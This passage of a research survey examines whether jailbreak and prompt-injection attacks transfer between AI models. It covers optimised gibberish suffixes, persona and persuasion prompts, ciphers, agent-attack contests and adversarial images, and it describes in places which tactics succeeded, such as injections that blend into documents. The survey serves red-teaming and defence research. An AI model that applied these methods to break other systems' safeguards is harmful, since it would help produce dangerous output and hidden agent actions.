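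A stronger attack on the source model didn't improve transfer much either. Lin and colleagues modified GCG to push the model's internal activity towards the pattern it shows for harmless requests. Success on Llama 2 rose from 40% to 75%, but average success on the six targets rose only from 7.2% to 8.5%. They suggest that models differ in how they represent harmfulness.

### Translating gibberish into English

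The most informative experiment would change only whether a person can read a given attack. Li and colleagues came fairly close. They gave a language model a garbled suffix, told it what the suffix achieved, and asked it first what the suffix might mean and then to rewrite the whole prompt as ordinary English. In an initial test, perplexity fell from about 2,000 to about 14.

Garbled and translated prompts each got ten tries per request on seven commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic. On average, garbled prompts succeeded on 42.6% of requests and translated prompts on 81.8%. Translated prompts did better on all seven models, with leads ranging from 4.5 percentage points on GPT-3.5 (where garbled prompts already reached 91.5%) to 62.5 points on GPT-4 Turbo.

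Some of that gain came from two other changes. The researchers joined a second garbled suffix to the first before translating, and they also had the request reworded. Without those changes, the translated prompts averaged 61.8%, so a fairer estimate of the gain is about 19 points.

They also translated five suffixes, tried them on GPT-4o-mini, which was one of the seven targets, and picked the one that did best. That suffix reached 65.5% there, while the five averaged 53.9% and the worst reached 42.5%. Ten garbled suffixes from the same source model together reached 27.5%, so translation seems to have helped even without picking the best suffix.

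It is harder to tell whether the translations had the same content as the originals, because gibberish has no single correct translation and the researchers encouraged the translator to guess. Prompts built on Vicuna-13B succeeded on GPT-4o-mini 29.5% of the time when Vicuna translated them and 46.5% when Llama-3.1-8B did. Llama might have recovered more of the meaning, or it might just be better at writing jailbreaks.

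A comparison with Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) suggests that the writer's skill accounts for a good deal of the success. In TAP, one language model writes readable attacks and revises them using the target's replies, without using gibberish. With Llama-3.1-8B as the writer, TAP reached 52.5% on GPT-4o-mini, about the same as the average translated suffix. The translations did this without any feedback from the target, so the suffix may well have contributed something. The experiments lack a control that translates random gibberish, since all the ablations start from an optimised suffix.

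Li and colleagues found some other evidence that the suffixes contained usable ideas. When they added two instructions about writing style from one translation to an existing handwritten jailbreak, its success rate rose from 60.5% to 73.5% on GPT-4 Turbo and from 92.5% to 96.5% on GPT-3.5.

Simply rewording an attack in fluent English doesn't have the same effect, and can make it stop working. Lin and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase their attacks without telling it what the prompts were for, then tried the paraphrases on Llama 2. GCG's success rate fell from 40% to 1%, and AutoDAN-Liu's fell from 11% to 1%, though a 100-token cap on the paraphrases may have cut some longer prompts short. Li and colleagues' translator, by contrast, was working from the prompt's goal and could write towards it.

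The translated prompts also worked on Llama 2, which had resisted most other transferred attacks. On a separate set of 104 requests with a strict judge, they succeeded 93.3% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter version and 90.4% on the 13-billion-parameter version. AutoDAN-Zhu and AdvPrompter stayed below 5% on both, although each exceeded 70% on GPT-3.5, Vicuna and Mistral. Meade and colleagues also found that two more fluent methods failed on preference-trained models. So fluent prompts can transfer to a well-defended model, but most methods of generating them don't produce ones that do.

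### Gibberish built on several models

Kumar and colleagues provide the clearest case of gibberish beating fluent text. They ran GCG on two Vicuna and two Guanaco models at once and kept every suffix that worked on all four, including intermediate ones that GCG would normally discard. Then they trained a language model, AmpleGCG-Plus, to write more like them.

AmpleGCG-Plus succeeded on 18% of requests to GPT-4o and 24% of requests to GPT-4o-mini. AdvPrompter, the fluent method, succeeded on 4% for both targets. Two judges had to agree before an attempt counted as a success, so lenient scoring is unlikely to explain the difference. However, the test had only 50 requests, so the difference on GPT-4o is between nine successes and two.

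The comparison also gave gibberish an important advantage, because AmpleGCG-Plus learned from suffixes that had already worked on four models, while AdvPrompter trains against one model at a time. A generator of fluent prompts might have done just as well if it had been trained on prompts that worked on the same four models. The result is good evidence that fluency can't make up for a poor choice of source models, but it isn't evidence that gibberish transfers better when everything else is equal.

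The number of tries also made a large difference. Kumar and colleagues cite a 12% success rate on GPT-3.5 for ordinary GCG suffixes built on several models, while AmpleGCG-Plus reached 96% with 200 tries per request. Generating many gibberish suffixes takes little compute once the model that writes them has been trained, so an attacker who can send many queries loses less by using gibberish instead of readable prompts.

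Their training experiments suggest, however, that gibberish suffixes may have something in common with language. A model that had already learned ordinary text became better at writing these suffixes than one trained from scratch. When the researchers trained both on all the available suffixes, the first model's success rate on Llama 2 was 96% and the second's was 74%.

### Newer methods and newer targets

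Most of the targets so far date from 2024 or earlier. Some later work tests fluent attacks on newer models, but the attacker refines the prompt on the target itself, so it doesn't test transfer.

Basani and Zhang (*GASP*, 2024) trained a language model to write fluent suffixes and used the target's replies to improve it. They report success rates of 47% on GPT-4o and 59% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The attacks queried each target directly and repeatedly, so the results have no source rate or retention and can't be compared with the transfer rates above.

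They do help show when fluency costs strength. With one try per request and the same published judge, the results on five open models were:

| Attack | Mistral-7B | Falcon-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3-8B | Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 22 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 17 |
| GASP (fluent) | 56 | 53 | 7 | 9 | 15 |

GASP did much better than GCG on Mistral and Falcon, which have weaker defences, but no better on the three Llama models. A fluent method can beat an unconstrained one even in a direct attack, because GCG often fails to find the best suffix available to it. But a study that used only models with weaker defences would probably overstate how useful fluency is.

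Basani and Zhang also checked readability with people, while many studies rely on perplexity. They asked 52 participants to rate prompts from four methods without knowing which method produced them. Participants rated GASP's prompts the easiest to read in about 79% of responses. They often found AutoDAN-Liu's prompts hard to interpret, even though many papers class them as fluent.

In 2026, Hofer and colleagues compared TAP and GCG as prompt injection attacks on AI agents. They built one version of each attack to work across many tasks. On Qwen3-4B, the fluent attack, TAP, was again stronger, succeeding 45.2% of the time compared with 24.1% for GCG.

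On travel-booking tasks, a type the search hadn't included, TAP lost little of its strength against Qwen3-4B, while GCG lost considerably more. Fluent text also carried over better to situations outside the search in Zhu and colleagues' single-request test.

The same didn't hold for TAP prompts refined on GPT-5. They rarely worked, and never on the travel tasks, so fluent attacks can evidently overfit too.

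The quality of machine-written prompts also depends on the model that writes them. On Qwen3-4B, the attack built for many tasks succeeded 45.2% of the time when GPT-5 wrote it and 10.7% when the smaller GPT-5-mini did. For attacks built for a single task, the rates were closer, at 44.6% and 36.6%. Writing one prompt that works across many tasks seems to take more skill, so using a weaker model could make fluent attacks look less general than they are.

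Hofer and colleagues didn't test whether TAP prompts built on Qwen3-4B transfer to GPT-5, but their examples give some reason to doubt it. Injections written as authoritative commands to drop the current task often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt. GPT-5 mostly ignored them and carried on with the user's task. The few injections that succeeded on GPT-5 blended in with the documents the agent would normally read, or presented the harmful action as a step the user's task required. Because blunt commands already work on Qwen3-4B, a search on that model doesn't need to find those subtler tactics, so it would probably produce readable prompts that fail on GPT-5.

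## Do attacks that people write in plain language carry over between models?

Human-written attacks often carry over between models, but mostly from well-defended models to weaker ones. In a public contest in late 2025, attacks that had beaten the most robust model worked 44% to 81% of the time on each of the others. Attacks that had beaten one of the weakest models never worked on the most robust one. Natural language probably helps too, but much of the evidence for that comes from a comparison with ciphers, which have other problems.

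A person attacking a chatbot usually chooses a strategy before choosing the words. Role-play gives the model a character who would answer the request. Persuasion gives it a reason to comply, such as an expert's approval. Reframing presents the request as some other task, like writing a story, and a gradual conversation starts with harmless questions and works towards the forbidden one. Language models can also write attacks of all these kinds, and people also invent attacks that are hard to read, such as ciphers. Authorship and readability are therefore separate factors, and a study that varies both at once can't show which one mattered.

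### Twenty models and 33 strategies

Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025), in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, applied 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests, making 10,329 prompts. The strategies included personas, persuasion, ciphers and GCG suffixes from earlier work. They sent every prompt ten times to each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. A language model scored each of the roughly two million replies from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

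If the ten replies to a prompt score $s_1, \ldots, s_{10}$, then

$$\text{strength} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10} s_j, \qquad \text{success} = \max_j s_j.$$

Sampling ten replies mattered because, for nearly one prompt in five, the same model gave at least one reply that scored 0 and another that scored 1.

The researchers also measured how similarly two models represent ordinary text. They gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its activations at the end of each one, about four-fifths of the way through its layers. For every instruction, they then listed the 100 others whose activations were closest. If $G_A$ is the set of all such pairs of neighbours for model A, and $G_B$ the same for model B, the similarity is

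$$m = \frac{|G_A \cap G_B|}{|G_A \cup G_B|}.$$

If two models share 50 of every 100 neighbours, their score is 50/150, or 0.33. The measure compares lists of neighbours rather than activations, so it works for models of different sizes.

Prompts that were stronger on the source model were more likely to succeed on the target, and strength generally predicted success better when the two models were similar. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, though some dissimilar pairs showed strong transfer. The pattern was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation loose.

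These results show how well a prompt's strength on the source predicts its success on the target, but they don't give a transfer rate. The statistic is the chance that a prompt that worked on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed. It could be 100% even if only a handful of prompts worked on the target, and Angell said success rates were often quite low. An audience member also objected that a model before and after refusal training would represent harmless prompts almost identically but refuse very differently. Angell accepted that such counterexamples could exist.

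### Making the source more like the target

To test whether similarity causes transfer, Angell and colleagues trained source models to imitate a target's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. They also trained each source model on its own refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests, and never used the target's replies to such requests. With Qwen-2.5-14B as the source and Gemma-2-27B as the target, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59. For two other pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.12.

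Transfer of the original 10,329 prompts rose for all three pairs because training changed which prompts counted as strong on the source. The target hadn't changed, so no prompt had become better at attacking it. For example, Qwen-2.5-7B was very vulnerable to one well-known persona prompt that Llama-3.1-8B resisted. After training on Llama's harmless answers and its own refusals, Qwen mostly resisted the prompt too, so it dropped off the list of strong attacks. The trained source was therefore better for picking out prompts that work on the target, which is useful to an attacker but weaker evidence about why jailbreaks work.

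In their other, more demanding test, they built new GCG suffixes on each source model before and after the training. The suffixes built afterwards transferred better at every strength threshold, and the gains were larger for larger models. This is modest evidence that similarity causes transfer, because the test covered only three pairs and one training set-up. The suffixes were gibberish, so the result also shows that readable attacks aren't the only ones that benefit from similarity.

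### Personas against ciphers

The later version of the paper, *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*, accepted at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, adds that persona-style jailbreaks transferred "far more often" than ciphers. The researchers suggest that natural-language attacks exploit representations that models share, while ciphers rely on quirks of individual models. They present this as a qualitative pattern. Individual personas can still transfer unevenly. The well-known one that Qwen-2.5-7B fell for was very effective on only three to six of the 20 models.

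The comparison is much more about natural language than human authorship. People invented the ciphers too, and the more transferable group, which Angell calls "persona-based", includes some methods in which a language model rewrites the request.

Ciphers can also fail because the model can't decode them, which has nothing to do with safety training. In one of Angell's examples, a model given a malware request with its vowels removed replied with ordinary instructions for logging in to another computer. That counts as a failed attack even though the model didn't refuse. Eight of the 20 models had 3 billion parameters or fewer and probably weren't good at decoding, so part of the gap between personas and ciphers may reflect decoding ability. If so, ciphers might transfer better between more capable models.

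*Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reports results for several kinds of attack on the same 520 requests. The table shows the percentage of first replies that a judge considered harmful.

| Attack | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 3.7 |
| GCG suffix | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| GPTFuzzer (recombines existing jailbreak prompts) | 10.2 | 10.4 |
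| Arabic in Latin letters | 42.5 | 26.9 |
| Persuasion | 48.1 | 54.6 |

Persuasion worked about half the time, while GCG did no better than the bare request. But the transliterated Arabic also did well, especially on the smaller model, so an attack doesn't have to be in plain English to work on several models. People do write Arabic this way, which may be why it did better than ciphers generally do. GPTFuzzer's results show that borrowing from old jailbreaks isn't enough for an attack to carry over.

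### Fewer refusals don't always mean more harm

Zhang and colleagues then evolved their own personas. They started from 35 descriptions of fictional characters, had a language model blend and reword them, and kept the versions that produced the fewest refusals. After 40 rounds on one model, they tried the best persona on other models. All figures are percentages.

| Persona evolved on | Tested on | Refusals without → with persona | Harmful replies without → with persona | Persuasion alone → with persona |
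|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o-mini | 98.7 → 1.3 | 4.8 → 5.0 | 48.1 → 68.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | 99.2 → 1.5 | 3.7 → 4.8 | 54.6 → 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6 → 24.6 | 0.2 → 9.6 | 59.8 → 80.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | 99.6 → 87.5 | 4.6 → 5.6 | 49.3 → 80.5 |
| GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 | 98.7 → 62.7 | 1.9 → 3.3 | 48.9 → 63.6 |

The persona hardly raised the rate of harmful replies on either GPT-4o-mini or GPT-4o. Instead of refusing outright, both models deflected the request. A study that counted only refusals would therefore report near-perfect transfer from GPT-4o-mini to GPT-4o. The search rewarded fewer refusals, so deflection is roughly what one would expect it to produce.

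The same personas did produce more harmful replies when combined with persuasion, and this effect carried over well. They added 20.0 points on GPT-4o-mini, where the search took place, and 14.7 to 31.2 points on the four other models. The largest gain was on Llama, where the persona alone had barely reduced refusals, so testing a persona by itself can evidently miss most of its effect.

Knowledge of which tactics work can also carry over, even when no single prompt does. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) describes a program that learns by trial and error which tactics to combine. The researchers trained it against Llama-3 and ran it on Mistral without retraining. A cautious version succeeded 31.2% of the time and a more aggressive one 55.5%, or 86% and 98% of their success rates without a change of model. WildTeaming, an existing method, reached 25.2%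 on Mistral. Because the program writes new prompts for the new target, these figures measure how well a strategy transfers and shouldn't be compared with figures for fixed prompts.

### What public contests found

Gray Swan AI has run contests in which people try to make AI agents misbehave. The first, described in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), ran for a month in spring 2025. Nearly 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts on 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. When the researchers tried successful attacks on other models, the attacks that had worked on robust models transferred best. Attacks also transferred well between models from the same developer.

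In one participant's template, only the task changed each time. The template worked on 58%, 50% and 45% of tasks against three Gemini models, and on 33% against both Command-R and Llama 3.3 70B.

The late-2025 contest covered only prompt injections hidden in what the agent reads. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 8,648 successes in about 272,000 attempts by 464 people. An attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and, in most scenarios, hid it from the user. The researchers replayed 2,679 successful attacks on 15 models. The table gives the success rates in per cent, grouped by the model each attack originally succeeded against.

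| Attacks that had beaten | On Claude Opus 4.5 | On other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (44 attacks) | source model | 44–81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | at least 12 | up to 69 |
| GPT-5.1, GPT-5 and Grok 4 | 1–5 | over 10 |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0 | 1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64 on weaker models |

Many attacks also failed when the researchers replayed them on the model they had originally worked on. Replays did comparatively well on the Claude and GPT models, but even there the researchers give the success rate only as 50% or more. The Opus attacks may therefore have worked about as often on some other models as on Opus.

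Dziemian and colleagues conclude that beating a robust model requires exploiting a weakness that many models share, while simpler tricks are enough to beat a weak model. That seems right to me but incomplete, because attacks that people write can clearly overfit too. The researchers published 95 attacks that worked on Qwen but on none of the closed models.

These contests are better evidence of how inventive human attackers are than of whether plain language helps attacks transfer. The three strategies that transferred best in the second contest, at around 30%, were writing out the exact action for the agent to take, imitating special syntax, and faking earlier messages in the conversation. A person can read such attacks, but they don't look much like ordinary prose. The contests also had no gibberish attacks for comparison.

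Language models can write these attacks too. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model trained to attack other models, which had a much higher average success rate than the human red-teamers on scenarios from the late-2025 contest. The researchers caution that this doesn't mean the model is better than people in general.

Neither contest provides much evidence about attacks that build up gradually over a conversation. The first allowed them, but its search for universal attacks covered only single messages, and the second limited attackers to one message. Conversations are also awkward to transfer, because each message responds to what the source model wrote. If the target replies differently, the next message may make no sense, and an attacker who adjusts it is attacking the target directly, reusing only the strategy.

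### Shared gaps or surviving prompts

One explanation for this transfer is that safety training leaves similar gaps in every model. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests in familiar forms, but models can follow requests in many forms that this training doesn't cover, a problem researchers call mismatched generalisation. Models also learn to follow instructions and stay in character, which can conflict with refusing.

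Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, put harmful requests into verse and tried them on 25 models without adapting them to each one. Hand-written poems succeeded 62% of the time on average and machine-converted ones about 43%. The researchers had curated the hand-written poems, so the 62% may be higher than a typical poem would achieve. A follow-up, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026), reports that stories also worked on every model family tested, again without changes for individual models.

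Some evidence also suggests that different jailbreaks exploit a common weakness within individual models. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery derived a correction to a model's activations from one class of jailbreak and found that it also made quite different classes less effective. This fits the earlier work on the refusal direction, but the study compared kinds of attack and didn't test transfer between models.

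The rival explanation is selection. People pass on prompts that work, so widely shared prompts may have already worked on several models. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one new prompt in ten works 60% of the time on any model, and the other nine work 2% of the time. New prompts would then work 7.8% of the time on average. But prompts that have worked on one model would work on a second about 47% of the time, and those that have worked on two would work on a third about 59% of the time.

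Selecting prompts that work on several models can produce transfer only if the models share some weakness. If success on one model didn't predict success on another, a prompt that had worked on ten models would be no more likely than a new one to work on an eleventh. The disagreement is therefore about how common broadly effective prompts are before anyone selects them.

This matters for comparisons between human and machine attacks. *HarmBench* (2024), an early framework for evaluating attacks, lists GCG alongside jailbreak templates from a public website and many other sources. A test of such templates against newly made suffixes would compare attacks already selected for success with attacks that were not. Selecting the best suffixes too would make the test fairer, and Huang and colleagues found that such selection could greatly increase transfer.

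The contests have the same problem, because participants could adapt an attack that had worked on one model for use on the next. An attack recorded against Opus may have already worked on several easier models. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this could inflate transfer. They also found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked across models, and four of the groups each came from a single person.

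To distinguish between the explanations, researchers could randomly assign each writer to one model, forbid published prompts and record every attempt. They could then try the successful attacks on models the writer had never seen. Most of these attacks should transfer if models share many of the same gaps, but few should if the prompts in circulation are just the rare ones that work on many models.

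The closest test so far used models that weren't in the contests. Attacks from the late-2025 contest worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro, and attacks from the earlier contest also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini. Contestants couldn't have selected attacks for these models, so the models must share some weaknesses with those in the contests. However, the contests included other models from the same developers, and all the attacks had already succeeded on at least one model.

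### How quickly prompts stop working

A published prompt can become much less effective within one generation of models, but nobody seems to have measured a reliable rate of decline. One set of attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. That gap somewhat exaggerates the effect of a prompt's age, because contestants had developed some of the attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro itself.

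Training can make a prompt stop working even if the developer has never seen it. *GPT-Red* reports that training against machine-written attacks raised robustness above 50% on whole classes of previously successful attacks that were left out of the training. So if an old prompt works less often on newer models, the developer may have patched that prompt, or the models may be harder to attack in general. Testing old prompts on successive models would measure the decline, and including unpublished prompts of the same age would help separate the two causes.

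Dziemian and colleagues expected their set of attacks to go out of date and planned a new contest every quarter. The organisers have since held contests more often than that. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025 and the first quarter of 2026, then in April, June, July and August.

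## What happens when the attack is an image shown to a vision-language model?

Images optimised to jailbreak a vision-language model nearly always work on that model but seldom on others. They transfer better if the attacker constrains their form, and legible text in an image can work on many models without being optimised for any of them. But barely visible changes that make a model misdescribe an image also transfer well, even to current commercial models. So an image can transfer because it contains meaning that models detect, whether or not people can see it.

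### How a picture reaches the language model

A vision-language model usually has three parts. The vision encoder, often CLIP or a similar model, turns the image into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent its content. A connector, typically a small neural network, converts the embeddings into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes them together with the user's text and writes a reply.

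Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) note in *FigStep* that the language model is usually an existing one that has already had safety training. Developers add the other two parts afterwards, and they released many popular open models without a thorough safety check of the whole system. A model can therefore learn to understand pictures without learning to refuse harmful requests shown in them.

An attacker who has the weights can compute how every pixel affects the reply, as in the panda attack. Pixels are also easier to optimise than text, because an image attack can make small changes to hundreds of thousands of colour values at once, while GCG has to replace whole tokens.

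Published image attacks mainly try to make the model either answer harmful requests (jailbreaks) or misdescribe the picture (mislabelling). Mislabelling doesn't have to overcome a refusal, so a high transfer rate for one kind of attack isn't evidence of a high rate for the other.

### Jailbreak images that worked only on their sources

In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested more than 40 open models with different encoders, language models and training data. They optimised each image to elicit harmful and useful replies to a set of requests. Claude 3 Opus then scored how harmful and how useful the replies were.

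They first attacked 30 models one at a time. Within 500 optimisation steps, every image worked on the model it was optimised against, whether or not the language model had been through safety training. The images transferred little or not at all to any other model, even one with the same vision encoder or the same language model.

Next they optimised images on three groups of eight models. Each image worked on all eight models in its group, including with new requests, but on no model outside it. This failure to transfer was surprising because using several source models had considerably improved transfer for image classifiers and GCG suffixes.

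The researchers then looked for transfer between nearly identical models. They took four models that started from the same components and shared some training data, and attacked the one trained on the least data. Its harm score reached about 87.5%. The image raised the other three models' scores from about 15% to between 40% and 60%.

Small differences in training weakened or removed the effect. An image built on a model after one pass through its training data scored about 40% on the same model after three passes, compared with about 30% without an attack. Transfer failed completely between a model whose connector and language model were trained together from the start and one that started from identical parts but had its connector trained alone first. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that transfer depends heavily on how the connector passes visual information to the language model.

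An attacker with many near-copies of the target can do much better. When the researchers attacked eight models very similar to the target, the harm score came close to its maximum, except on the model whose connector had been trained first. But outsiders are unlikely to have eight near-copies of a commercial model.

Schaeffer and colleagues don't claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible. They lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods, and said that optimising the images differently might have changed the result.

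### Are there too many pixels to choose from?

Their tentative explanation is that images give the attacker too many degrees of freedom. A GCG suffix of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of up to 160,000, can take at most about $10^{104}$ forms. Their images had 512 × 512 pixels with three colour values each, and each value could take 256 levels:

$$160{,}000^{20} \approx 10^{104}, \qquad 256^{512 \times 512 \times 3} \approx 10^{1{,}900{,}000}.$$

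There are so many possible images that a search can easily find one that exploits quirks of the source model, and apparently also one that exploits the separate quirks of eight models. Jailbreaking eight models at once took about as many steps as jailbreaking one, so the extra models can't have constrained the search much.

Limiting the size of the change would barely reduce this freedom. If each colour value had to stay within 16 levels of the original, it could still take up to 33 values, which leaves about $10^{1{,}200{,}000}$ possible images. A useful constraint would have to restrict the form of the image.

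The pixel count can't be the whole explanation, though, since attacks on image classifiers also adjust a huge number of pixels and often transfer. One likely difference is that an untargeted attack on a classifier succeeds with any wrong label, while a jailbreak image has to steer long replies to many different requests. The language models alone don't seem to prevent transfer, since *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) reports text jailbreaks that transferred within the model family Schaeffer and colleagues mainly used.

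### Constraining the form of the image

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a good test of the conjecture. Its attack, UltraBreak, optimizes an image to keep working when moved, rotated or resized, and penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The optimization targets replies with the right meaning instead of one exact wording.

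The constraints led the image to develop smooth shapes that look like text, although the researchers hadn't asked for an image that people could recognise. Without the constraints, the image had no visible structure. The researchers suggest that the text-like shapes transfer because many vision-language models learn to read text in pictures.

They then removed parts of the method to see what each contributed. The source model was Qwen2-VL-7B. The table shows success rates in per cent on two sets of harmful requests.

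| Version | Source, SafeBench | Four other models, SafeBench | Source, AdvBench | Four other models, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 81.6 | 71.8 | 72.7 | 57.6 |
| No constraints on the image | 89.8 | 52.0 | 63.3 | 29.9 |
| Exact wording instead of meaning | 72.4 | 55.8 | 57.7 | 40.1 |
| Text only, no image | 15.9 | 40.8 | 10.2 | 26.0 |

(The paper prints 25.5 for the last figure, but the four rates it lists average 26.0.)

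On SafeBench, removing the constraints made the attack stronger on its source model but lowered its success rate on the other models by almost 20 points. Retention fell from 88% to 58%, so the constraints clearly improved transfer. On AdvBench, the constrained image did better even on the source model, so a constraint can evidently help an attack generalise to new requests on the same model as well as to new models.

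Constraining the image wasn't enough by itself. When the attack had to make the model produce an exact wording, the constrained image reached only 55.8% on the other SafeBench targets. Cui and colleagues found that the constraints made the optimisation harder, and that aiming for a meaning instead of an exact wording made it easier again.

The averages across the four other models are hard to interpret because one of them, LLaVA, is so easy to attack. It answered 92.1% of SafeBench requests with the attack's text alone, slightly more than with the image added. Without LLaVA, the averages are about 24% for text alone, 41% with an unconstrained image and 66% with the constrained one. The constraints seem to help more on models that were harder to attack.

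A comparison with earlier attacks used five models other than the source model. VAJM optimises an image, and UMK optimises an image and a text suffix together. FigStep, the attack by Gong and colleagues, puts the harmful request in the image as legible text.

| Attack | Qwen2-VL-7B, SafeBench | Five other models, SafeBench | Five other models, AdvBench | Five other models, MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
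| None | 18.4 | 40.6 | 6.0 | 35.1 |
| VAJM | 1.0 | 41.5 | 5.6 | 28.2 |
| UMK | 97.8 | 20.0 | 5.2 | 21.8 |
| FigStep | 44.8 | 66.5 | – | – |
| UltraBreak | 81.6 | 71.1 | 52.2 | 58.5 |

The five models answered 40.6% of SafeBench requests with no attack, so UltraBreak's 71.1% is a gain of about 30 points. AdvBench shows the attack's effect more clearly because the models answered only 6.0% of its requests without an attack.

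UMK clearly overfit to its source model. It worked almost every time on that model, but on the others it did worse than sending the request alone. VAJM's result isn't really evidence about transfer, because the attack didn't work on its source model either. Its 41.5% success rate on the other models is about the rate at which they would have answered without the attack.

UltraBreak transferred less well to three small commercial models. On a set that left out the most harmful requests, GPT-4.1-nano, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Claude 3 Haiku answered an average of 20.0% of requests with no attack and 32.3% with UltraBreak. On GPT-4.1-nano, UMK did almost as well as UltraBreak (37.8% against 38.8%). None of the three models was its developer's strongest, so the test doesn't show whether constrained images can jailbreak the best-defended systems.

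Images built on larger source models generally transferred better, and larger target models were harder to attack. Images built on LLaVA transferred comparatively poorly, which Cui and colleagues attribute to its weak safety training. Similarly, human-written attacks that succeed only against weak models seldom work on strong ones.

### Writing the request in the picture

FigStep is about as readable as an image attack can be. The image shows the harmful request in plain lettering, and the accompanying text is harmless. The attack requires no optimisation, so there is no source model to overfit to.

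Gong and colleagues tried 500 requests on six open models. They gave each request five tries and counted it as a success if any of them worked. Asking directly succeeded on 44.8% of requests on average, and FigStep succeeded on 82.5%. People checked the replies, which avoids some of the problems with automatic judges.

The size of the gain depended on how well the model refused initially. Success rose from 23.8% to 82.6% on a version of MiniGPT-4 built on the chat version of Llama 2, but only from 83.4% to 85.2% on a version built on a 13-billion-parameter Vicuna. The largest gain, from 8.2% to 87.0%, was on CogVLM, but that model often failed to understand requests that came without a picture, so its low starting score was mostly not a sign of good safety training.

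Gong and colleagues also tested whether the image mattered apart from the wording. They sent each of 50 requests in two versions with the same words, one entirely in text and one with the harmful part in an image. The image version succeeded 92% of the time on LLaVA and 90% on MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2, compared with 60% and 30% for text alone. The words were equally readable in both versions, so readability can't explain the difference. They conclude that these models correctly interpret words in images, but that their safety training doesn't carry over to those words.

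This is another case of models sharing a gap in their safety training, as with the poems and stories. The gap also seems to have lasted. In Cui and colleagues' tests more than two years later, FigStep succeeded between 44.8% and 88.3% of the time on six other open models, five of them newer than the attack. Without LLaVA, one of the five models used for the averages, FigStep averages about 71% and UltraBreak about 67%.

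One UltraBreak image works for many requests, while FigStep needs a new picture for each, so FigStep is not universal in the usual sense. Its method does carry over between requests, though, and making a new picture takes almost no effort. Cui and colleagues didn't try FigStep on the commercial models, so their results don't show which attack would transfer better to those models.

Gong and colleagues also tested an unreadable version of FigStep. They optimised noise until the source model's vision encoder represented it much like the picture of the text. They tested both versions on 150 requests that MiniGPT-4 with Llama 2 had always refused when asked directly. The legible pictures succeeded on about 69% of them and the noise on 66%.

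So an image can become almost unreadable and still work nearly as well as an attack, provided the encoder still maps it to the same meaning. But this was a direct attack that needed the encoder's weights. The researchers didn't test whether the noise worked on models with a different encoder, and the legible text may well work better on those models.

### Small changes that make commercial models misdescribe a picture

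Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tried to make a model describe one photograph as if it were another. Their method, M-Attack, optimises a small alteration to the photograph using three public CLIP encoders at once. No colour value can change by more than 16 levels out of 255, and a person still sees the original picture.

The M-Attack paper reports that in earlier attacks that failed, the changes were spread almost evenly over the possible values and had little visible structure. Target models often described the altered pictures as "blurry" or "abstract". M-Attack instead tries to match many overlapping parts of the picture to the target photograph, which builds up recognisable details of it within the perturbation.

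*Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) later tested the attack on current models and introduced a stronger version. The table below shows success rates in per cent, with the first three columns from the 2025 study and the others from the 2026 one.

| Attack | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
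|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDiffVLM (diffusion) | 2 | 1 | 0 | – | – | – |
| AnyAttack | 42 | 48 | 23 | 28 | 19 | 31 |
| M-Attack | 95 | 78 | 29 | 40 | 40 | 85 |
| M-Attack-V2 | – | – | – | 60 | 61 | 97 |
| M-Attack-V2 with two more sources | – | – | – | 73 | 75 | 99 |

These transfer rates are high for attacks that never used the target model. The attacks also had to produce a particular false description to succeed, whereas most of the results for image classifiers counted any wrong answer.

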